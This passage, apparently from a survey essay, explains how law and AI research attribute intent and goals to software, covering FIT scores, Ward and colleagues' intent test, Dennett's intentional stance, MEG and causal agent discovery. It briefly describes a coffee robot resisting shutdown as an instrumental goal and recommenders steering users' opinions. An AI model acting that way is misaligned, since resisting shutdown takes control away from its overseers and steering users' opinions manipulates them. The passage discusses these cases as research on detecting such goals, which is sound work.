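| Volition | Subtasks and tool use that it starts itself | Acts only as prompted | Sustained self-direction |
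| Temporal commitment | Plans that survive delay and interruption | Abandons tasks at once | Withstands deliberate disruption |
| Coherence | Actions that fit its aims and explanations | Contradictory | Consistent across contexts |

The overall score is the plain average:

FIT score = (purpose + foresight + volition + temporal commitment + coherence) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Level 1 begins at a score of 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest keeping most systems at level 1 or 2, or at whatever level suits their use, for example by limiting their memory or requiring a person to approve important actions.

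An average can hide the most important differences. Suppose one system scores 4 for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 3 for coherence and only 1 for foresight. Another scores 4 for foresight and coherence, 3 for purpose and temporal commitment, and 2 for volition. Both average 3.2 and reach level 3. But the first would continue without foreseeing the damage, while the second would foresee it and wait for instructions more often. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by reporting the separate scores and matching restrictions to them, which seems more useful than the level.

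FIT has no results yet. The paper applies it only to a hypothetical program that drafts contracts, which it places at about 3.0 without giving the program's five separate scores. The paper calls FIT "a measurement proposal, not a validated benchmark", and has not established whether two evaluators would give the same system the same score.

FIT's legal basis is also weaker than it appears. Chiappetta and Mahari say they drew the dimensions from American case law and philosophy, but their reference list contains the Model Penal Code, treatises and articles, and no court decisions. Foresight and purpose correspond to recognised legal ideas, but averaging them has no legal counterpart because the law treats foreseeing a result and wanting it as different mental states. Like Gervais and Nay's factors, FIT scores the system as a whole, so it cannot show whether the system intended a particular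 harm.

### Separating an aim from a side effect

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention separately for each outcome. An agent (in the AI research sense) intends to cause an outcome by an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Put more simply, if someone would no longer act once a result was certain anyway, that result was their reason for acting.

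In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To add numbers, suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to Bob, his losses and risk from burning the garage amount to 4, and he doesn't care about the car.

| What is guaranteed | Bob's utility if he burns the garage | Bob's utility if he leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
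| The insurance money | 6 | 10 |
| The destruction of the car | 6 | 0 |

If Bob will get the money anyway, he prefers to leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car is doomed anyway, he still prefers the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect. The formal condition compares the policy that the agent chose with an alternative:

expected utility of the chosen policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with certain outcomes fixed as the chosen policy would have produced them

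This gives 6 ≤ 10 for the insurance money, which is true, and 6 ≤ 0 for the car, which is false. Fixing both outcomes together also gives 6 ≤ 10, so the pair satisfies the condition too. Ward and colleagues exclude the car by requiring the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the condition, which here is the money alone. Sometimes the smallest set has several members, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons would have been enough by itself.

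The definition also covers the steps towards a goal. Under it, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine, and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives, even if its designers wanted only the coffee. The definition is directly relevant to misalignment because it counts instrumental goals that nobody wanted as intended by the robot.

The same method can distinguish biased hiring software that rejects older applicants as an intended means from software that rejects them as a side effect. One program might mark applicants down for age because it predicts that older people will leave sooner. If someone else were certain to reject the older applicants, the program could ignore age and do just as well, so rejecting them was an intended means. Another program might mark applicants down for living far away, in a city where older applicants happen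 to live further out. It would still need its distance rule for younger applicants even if someone else rejected all the older ones, so rejecting older applicants was a side effect. A vendor that knew about those rejections would be in the position that Mobley alleged.

Ward and colleagues define only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome for itself or as a means. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who bombs an aircraft to collect insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers, but under this definition those deaths would be unintended, as in the case of the getaway driver and the pedestrian. The definition therefore matches purpose in the Model Penal Code and leaves out knowledge and recklessness.

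An observer can apply a version of the definition without knowing the system's utility function, by fixing an outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues do this with software that other researchers had trained to play *CoinRun*, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When the coin was placed directly in front of the player, the software still moved the player to the right. Reaching the coin was therefore not its reason for going right, although its developers had meant it to be. A version trained with coins in many places did respond to the new position.

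The test is harder to interpret with language models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. This was probably because the added sentence named the explosive and so alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. A simple reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped when that outcome was guaranteed. With a language model, an experimenter usually fixes an outcome by describing it, and the description can change the behaviour for other reasons.

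Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their main definition if the system makes the best choice under every possible change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best, and checking every combination of outcomes is impractical. Still, a court could have an expert rerun a hiring program with one outcome fixed, which is impossible with a human recruiter. Where experiments are impossible, Compagno's *A Counterfactual View of Intention* proposes a related method that can sometimes work from observation alone. Either method would show at most what the program was aiming at, and the court would still need a legal rule for treating that aim as the company's.

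### Objective standards instead

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that courts should avoid asking what software intends. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intention might exempt whoever uses them. Ayres and Balkin would instead hold people and companies to objective standards, chiefly reasonable care in designing, training and deploying the software, so that nobody gets a lighter duty by replacing a human with a program.

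Where the law requires intent, Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting purposefully, knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people responsible for the program had acted reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law's reasons for examining people's mental states do not apply to programs. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood that the messages were threatening, partly because fear of a mistaken conviction may keep people from saying lawful things. A program has no liberty to protect and is not afraid to speak. If a language model produces made-up criminal accusations against a real person, Ayres and Balkin would therefore treat the model like a defectively designed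 product. They would ask whether the company used reasonable care in testing the model and filtering its output, rather than look for malice.

This argument's weak point is that people pay the damages, and they can be deterred even if software can't. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this by keeping the ordinary rules, with some adjustments, for humans who publish what a model writes. But their presumption would change discrimination law considerably. If Workday could foresee that its tools would reject more older applicants, the tools would count as intending it, and the distinction that defeated Mobley's claims would largely disappear. In the hacking example, a careless developer could be treated the same as a deliberate intruder, which may be acceptable when the remedy is compensation but is much harder to defend when the penalty is prison.

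Gervais and Nay call Ayres and Balkin's view "metaphysical denial" and say that Ayres and Balkin underestimate how often the law already finds intent without examining anyone's mind. The criticism is overstated, because Ayres and Balkin propose attributing intent as one of their two methods, and Gervais and Nay cite them for it elsewhere in the article. Both pairs want humans to remain responsible, but they differ mainly over what evidence matters. Gervais and Nay would have a court examine how persistently and independently the system behaved, while Ayres and Balkin would concentrate on what its makers and users should have done.

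The objective approach seems better for compensating victims because it works even when the software has no clear goal, and a claimant doesn't have to prove one. But it can treat an aim and a side effect alike when both were foreseeable, although they need different remedies. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that Alice's car is inside. Alice can save her car by parking it elsewhere, since Bob's plan doesn't depend on destroying it. But if the insurer stops covering fires, Bob may flood the garage instead. Likewise, a developer who blocks one route to an outcome that the software is pursuing should expect it to try another. Reasonable care would therefore sometimes include finding out what the software is aiming at, even if the court never has to decide whether it intended anything.

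## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

One way to identify a program's goal is to adopt Daniel Dennett's intentional stance and check how well a supposed goal predicts the program's behaviour. Researchers have since turned this check into calculations, which are useful for trained models because their developers don't write a goal into them. But people can invent a goal to fit almost any behaviour, so the approach needs a way to tell which goals help predict it.

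### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting behaviour. The first, the *physical stance*, uses what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second, the *design stance*, assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended. It lets almost anyone predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether the clock has a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium would require the physical stance.

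The intentional stance ignores the design as well. It has four steps:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been exposed to.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps six are worth considering. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win can ignore the other moves without seeing its code.

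Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is a matter of fact. Dennett therefore denies that beliefs depend on who is watching, even though a clever enough observer could manage without the stance. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers by tracking particles alone as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians would still miss something real, because countless other finger movements, or another broker altogether, would have had the same effect on the market.

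### The thermostat

Dennett says a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature". He would allow it about half a dozen beliefs, but he notes that they are hardly about temperature, because the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and switch.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. The new thermostat can see people shivering, infer from a map and a calendar that Winnipeg in December is cold, buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the system harder to use for anything except heating a room, and so gives its internal states a more definite meaning. He finds no point at which the system suddenly becomes a true believer.

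The simple thermostat is a hard case because the intentional stance works but adds almost nothing. "If the room is below 20°, switch on the heat" gives the same predictions as "it wants the room at 20°". Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a "unity condition" that helps with such cases. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, but the goal unites them. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, because one switch accounts for everything it does. The improved thermostat might pass, since buying fuel and checking for draughts have little in common except the goal of a warm room.

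### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the question as a comparison between two kinds of prediction, leaving out the design stance. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises.

Three of Dennett's examples illustrate when a goal is the best explanation of behaviour. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes a few words. A thermostat falls between the two because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as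 an agent. AlphaGo's network is purely reactive, so a system can count as an agent by this standard without planning.

The observer starts by giving the two hypotheses equal odds. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture: many possible rules for a device, and many possible goals for an agent. After watching the system, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D)

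A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the mixture of agents, and D is its probability under the mixture of devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10^14 possible rules. An agent's goal was to reach a particular one of the four balloons, and it could make mistakes at some rate. The table gives the negative logarithm of each mixture's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

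| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
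| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

Some of the results depend heavily on which agents the observer considers. In the row with two balloons, the agents could occasionally change goals. Without that allowance their figure was 92.1, and the device explanation would have scored better. The wall-following triangle could be described as having the goal of avoiding walls, but that goal wasn't among the four. Orseau and colleagues reply that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the behaviour without any goal. That is fair, but if the right goal had been on the list, the two explanations might have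 scored as closely as they do for the thermostat.

The random triangle shows another limitation. The calculation gives a 92% probability that it is a device, which means only that the device mixture fits its moves slightly better than the other mixture does. A model that gave all four moves an equal chance at every step would score 138.6 and beat both.

For a more general version, Orseau and colleagues would halve a description's weight for every extra bit of length. This weighting has trouble distinguishing agents from devices if it ignores computing time. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding a fixed program that works out the best actions for its goal, so the device description is longer by at most the length of that program. Penalising devices for computing time restores the difference, but it can make nearly everything look like an agent, because agents are not penalised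 for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising long goals more heavily to compensate. They accept that the final probability is subjective and reflects the observer's assumptions.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into two classes. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a goal-based prediction with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare such a prediction with an input-output rule.

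In their running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility function is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

Testing how well "it wants cheese" predicts the mouse's behaviour requires knowing what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. A system can pursue a goal imperfectly, so the method covers every average utility the mouse could achieve and, for each, uses the most random policy that achieves it. The method's name refers to entropy because entropy is a measure of randomness. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.

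For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

probability of an option = exp(β × expected utility of that option) / sum over all options of exp(β × expected utility)

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, the policy chooses at random. As β increases, it chooses the best option more reliably, and when β is negative, it favours the worst.

MEG is the score of whichever policy in this family best predicts the system:

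MEG = maximum over the family of the average, over the system's actual behaviour, of the sum over decisions of [log(probability that the family's policy gave to the chosen option) − log(1 / number of options)]

The second logarithm is the score random guessing would get. Subtracting it ensures that MEG is never negative, because the family includes random guessing.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is the policy that also goes there 80% of the time, which has β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its average log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, MEG is 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms. In bits, the two MEG values are 0.28 and 1.

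### Two options in general

The same calculation gives a simple formula for any system that repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the better one with probability p, provided the stakes are the same each time. A policy in the family picks the better option with some probability q, and β can be set to produce any q. Its average log probability is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest when q = p. That maximum is minus the entropy of p:

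H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Random guessing scores log₂(1/2) = −1, so MEG = 1 − H(p) bits.

| Chance of picking the better option | Best-fitting β | Entropy in bits | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten two-way choices by a system with p = 0.9 provide about 5.3 bits of evidence on average. If the system gets nine of the ten right, that outcome is about 40 times (2^5.3) as likely under the goal-based prediction as under guessing. Longer tasks can provide more evidence and so allow higher scores. A score of 5 is half the maximum for ten two-way choices but the full maximum for five.

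MEG measures more than predictability. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it reaches the cheese only half the time, so its score for the goal of reaching the cheese is 0.

In the table's first row, a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores the same as one that finds it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues explain that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance was an accident, and consistent failure is no accident either. Making the score negative when the system does worse than chance would distinguish the two. The sign seems essential for detecting misalignment, since software that reliably works against its user's wishes would otherwise score the same as software that serves them.

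Rescaling the utility function does not change the MEG score. Earlier methods for inferring goals from behaviour kept β fixed, so doubling a perfect mouse's utilities to +2 and −2 would have made it seem more devoted to cheese. With MEG, β halves to compensate. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect.

### When nobody knows the goal

An investigator often suspects that a system has a goal without knowing exactly what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences, though nobody can say in which direction. In such cases, they calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and keep the highest result. If the only outcome of interest is whether the mouse gets cheese, they need to try just three kinds of utility function, in which the mouse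 prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

The measure needs a further adjustment for software that takes instructions. Suppose someone tells the mouse to fetch the cheese on half of its trips and to leave it alone on the rest, and the mouse always obeys. Its score is zero if the outcome of interest is the cheese alone, but 1 bit if the outcome also includes the instruction.

MEG can also detect instrumental goals. If a system's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state must be at least as high as its score for next week's. An investigator therefore doesn't have to look indefinitely far ahead. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show whether the system is pursuing that state for its own sake or as a means to something else.

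### The algorithms and the cliff

When there are many decisions, a computer can find the best β by guessing a value, working backwards from the last decision to find the matching policy, and comparing that policy's average utility with the system's. It raises β if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. The mouse that finds cheese 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. A policy with β = 0 earns 0, so the computer raises β until the policy also earns 0.6, at β = log 2.

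When the goal is unknown, the program adjusts the utility function at the same time, representing it with a small neural network. This search can get stuck on a goal that is good but not the best, so in general it gives only a lower bound on the true score.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both methods in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The software starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. It earns +10 for a step onto the goal, −10 for a step onto the cliff and −1 for any other step. On 30% of moves, wind pushes it one square further up than intended.

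One experiment tested a good policy with random moves mixed in. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search could find. With 90%, both were close to zero. The 2.4 is surprisingly low for software that acts optimally nine times in ten. One likely reason is that the policies in MEG's family make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while random moves are as common beside the cliff as elsewhere.

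The other experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by extending it over more squares.

| Length of the goal in squares | Score for the real reward | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward mostly fell as the goal grew, because many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the software was pursuing the goal. The score for the best goal found, in the right-hand column, stayed high because the software always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the real reward does. In the first row this score is lower than the one for the real reward, presumably because the search missed the best-scoring goal. The software was optimal for the real reward, but an investigator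 who relied on the highest score would have attributed a narrower goal to it.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Critics of the whole approach can construct a utility function for any behaviour by assigning 1 whenever the system does what it was going to do anyway and 0 otherwise. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which also maximises expected utility under some utility function. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

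An even simpler function assigns zero to every outcome. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that this function is consistent with every system, since no choice is worse than another. It isn't a problem for MEG, because when all outcomes are equally good, the only policy in the family is random choice and the score is 0. The made-to-measure function is a bigger problem because it predicts the behaviour perfectly.

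Dennett raised the same problem with the lectern in his lecture room. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that this prediction gives us nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

The formal measures need a rule with the same effect. MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions from what the utility function can reward, so it can reward the mouse for getting cheese but not for going left in itself. They accept that without this restriction every deterministic system would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they say, it would be of little use to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

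The restriction helps less when actions and outcomes are closely linked. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can be credited with the goal of setting the room to 20°. If a thermostat's heating is stuck on in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the stakes are equal, it scores 0 for keeping the room comfortable. But it scores a full bit per decision for making the room as hot as possible, even though temperature is an outcome, not an action. A working thermostat scores a full bit for comfort, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG doesn't distinguish any of them from a simple reactive rule because it compares them only with random choice. A high score therefore seems more informative alongside the kind of comparison that Orseau and colleagues make.

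Orseau and colleagues use another remedy, which is to penalise complicated goals. A utility function that lists everything a system does is as long as the list, so it has no advantage over describing the system as a device. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes Vanessa Kosoy's related proposal to look for a goal much simpler than the behaviour needed to achieve it. AlphaGo would score high on such a measure and the twitching creature would score low.

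However, simplicity doesn't always identify the right goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider explanations that combine what a person wants with how the person acts on those wants. They prove that an explanation in which the person wants exactly the opposite can be about as simple as the true one. Someone who eats well might want food and be good at getting it, or might hate food and be bad at avoiding it. MEG excludes most such explanations by assuming a particular kind of imperfect rationality. It still allows β to be negative, so the mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as the mouse that finds it.

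### Choosing what to measure

A MEG score depends on which outcomes the investigator thinks of checking. If software is strongly directed towards something that nobody measures, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that finding no such evidence doesn't show that the software has no goals.

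Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the problem is more fundamental. They imagine a maze without cheese, where every mouse has a MEG of 0 for cheese. Since 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, all the mice are equally directed towards cheese. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it goes. On the evidence reading, 0 is the right answer in both cases, because a cheese-loving mouse and an indifferent one would behave alike.

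Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Any of these goals could predict the same run, and MEG can tell them apart only if the test includes situations where they lead to different choices.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in MEG, which covers only the situations a system encounters. In *CoinRun*, for example, "get the coin" and "go right" would have predicted the software's behaviour about equally well until someone moved the coin. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and they therefore spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment in tests might help. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing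 Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) adds that circumstances can hide ability, as when a better card player loses because of a bad hand.

MEG also mixes motivation with competence. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try as hard as any other and still score only 0.28. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's performance with the best its abilities would allow.

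The method also has practical limits. An investigator needs to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so recordings of past behaviour are not enough. The calculation may be too slow for large problems, and the published experiments were small enough to run on a laptop. Rajcic and Søgaard add that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move may depend on the other's. Existing methods for solving such problems become exponentially slower as the number of possible decisions grows.

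MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside the system might avoid some of these difficulties, but this approach has its own problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is rather weak evidence about larger models, because the classifier used only the raw weights and not what the networks did with their inputs.

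Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a system fits the model that an observer has chosen. Abel and colleagues similarly hold that any judgment about agency depends on a frame of reference, including where the observer draws the system's boundary and what counts as a meaningful goal. Dennett would presumably agree that the observer chooses the model but deny that this rules out objective measurement, since for him the success of a chosen stance is a fact. His view seems right for MEG, because two investigators who agree on the decisions, the outcomes and the utility functions should calculate the same score for the same behaviour. But they can't use the formula to settle a disagreement about which outcomes matter.

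## Causal and philosophical conditions for agency

Moving the coin in *CoinRun* showed that the software was not going right in order to reach it, which nobody could have learned by watching ordinary games. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds on this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit fits this definition because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not fit, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. But the rock stops water perfectly, so a method that looks only at behaviour might mistake it for an agent. The paper makes this criticism of the comparison between agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues.

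### Finding a decision by experiment

The method uses a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, with cheese at the right end 90% of the time and at the left end otherwise. The mouse's choice of direction affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way.

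Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. The chance of slipping is the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed apart from the policy, and runs many rounds so that the mouse can learn about the change. If the policy changes too, the experimenter draws an arrow from the altered mechanism to the policy. Moving the cheese in a single round would not work, because the mouse could not learn that it had moved.

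If p is the chance that the mouse goes where it meant to, and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, then:

chance of getting the cheese by choosing right = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
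| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that wants cheese will respond to both the ice and the location of the cheese, so both mechanisms get an arrow to its policy. Two more experiments show what the mouse is after:

1. The experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, wherever the mouse is. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese leads to nothing further in this graph, so the mouse's response to it does not depend on any later effect. The method labels the cheese a utility.
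2. The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by carrying it to a random square. The policy no longer responds to where the cheese is. The mouse had therefore been choosing for the sake of the consequences, and the method labels its choice a decision.

The second experiment excludes things that merely react. Warm weather melts the ice and so changes the chance of slipping, but the ice would melt even if slipping had no effect on anything.

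Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, which is a demanding assumption for a real mouse or program. Another fails when two agents, such as a robot and a person, share one utility. The method then assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

The definition can also identify influence that a simpler diagram omits. To stop content recommenders from pushing users towards extreme views, some researchers proposed rewarding the recommenders for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. But developers usually fit such a model to past clicks, so if people started to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender would still influence its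 users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

### When the adapting is already over

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a unit that cools the room when it receives the same signal. An ordinary thermostat would keep sending the signal in a cold room, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

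In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. Developers then typically freeze the resulting policy. For most software trained this way, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the frozen policy as one. This is awkward for anyone worried about deployed software, since the frozen policy is what will buy groceries or reject job applicants. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

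Language models make the case harder because their answers can change even when their weights are frozen. If a frozen model runs the heating and someone types "the switch now works in reverse", the model may well send the opposite signal. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people adapt when suitably informed, for instance in words, and the model seems to have done the same. But the sentence could equally be another input to an unchanged policy. Whether the model adapted depends on whether the experimenter treats the sentence as a way of informing it or as part of its situation. It would be more revealing to reverse the switch without telling the model and check whether it changes its signal after a few failures.

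MacDermott and colleagues, whose MEG measure grew out of this work, object that the result depends on how someone draws the diagram. In a mouse example with the same causal structure, the method finds an agent only if the diagram includes mechanisms. This objection isn't very damaging, because without mechanisms the method has nothing to experiment on. They also object that the method gives only a yes or a no, which seems a more serious limitation. A program that adapts after three failures and one that needs three million would both count as agents.

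### A boundary and norms of its own

Some philosophers and biologists think that adapting is not enough for agency. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require a system to maintain its own boundary, be an active source of what it does, and act according to norms it generates itself. They apply these conditions to several cases, including the four below.

| Case | Own boundary | Source of the activity | Own norms | Agent |
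|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person having Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The boundary condition requires a system to be a network in which every process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and in which any process would run down if isolated. In a bacterium, for example, chemical reactions produce the membrane that keeps those same reactions going. A clock has clear edges but fails the condition because its parts don't keep one another in existence.

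A system can be the source of an activity without supplying all the energy for it. A gliding bird, for example, lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask whether the system adjusts the conditions of its exchange with its surroundings. A diver who jumps off a cliff does this, even though the diver then falls much as anyone else would.

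The norms arise because the system can fail to sustain itself. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps the network going, and poison is bad because it destroys the network, whatever an observer thinks. The definition is not limited to living things, and Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that a self-sustaining set of habits might also qualify. But they exclude systems that only satisfy norms set from outside, such as a program that optimises "an externally fixed function". An AI agent that only pursued a target set by its developer would therefore not qualify, however resourceful it was.

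Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to language models. People build and maintain the models, and it is hard to say whether the system is the text being processed, the network or the hardware. The models' norms come from a training objective that others chose, and nothing is at stake for a model if it fails. Models come closer to meeting the remaining condition, that an agent be a source of its own behaviour. A prompt starts the model, but memory, planning and tools let it write much of its own later input. Barandiaran and Almendros still conclude that language models are not autonomous agents, but accept that someone who defines agency as the processing of representations could comfortably conclude the opposite.

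### Beliefs and desires that cause action

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, hold that an AI system can be an agent in roughly the philosopher Donald Davidson's sense. Its actions must rest on states such as beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and be caused by them. For example, someone who wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen turns on the kitchen light. The desire and the belief explain the action because they caused it. If the person had bumped into the switch, they could have had the same desire and belief without either explaining why the light came on.

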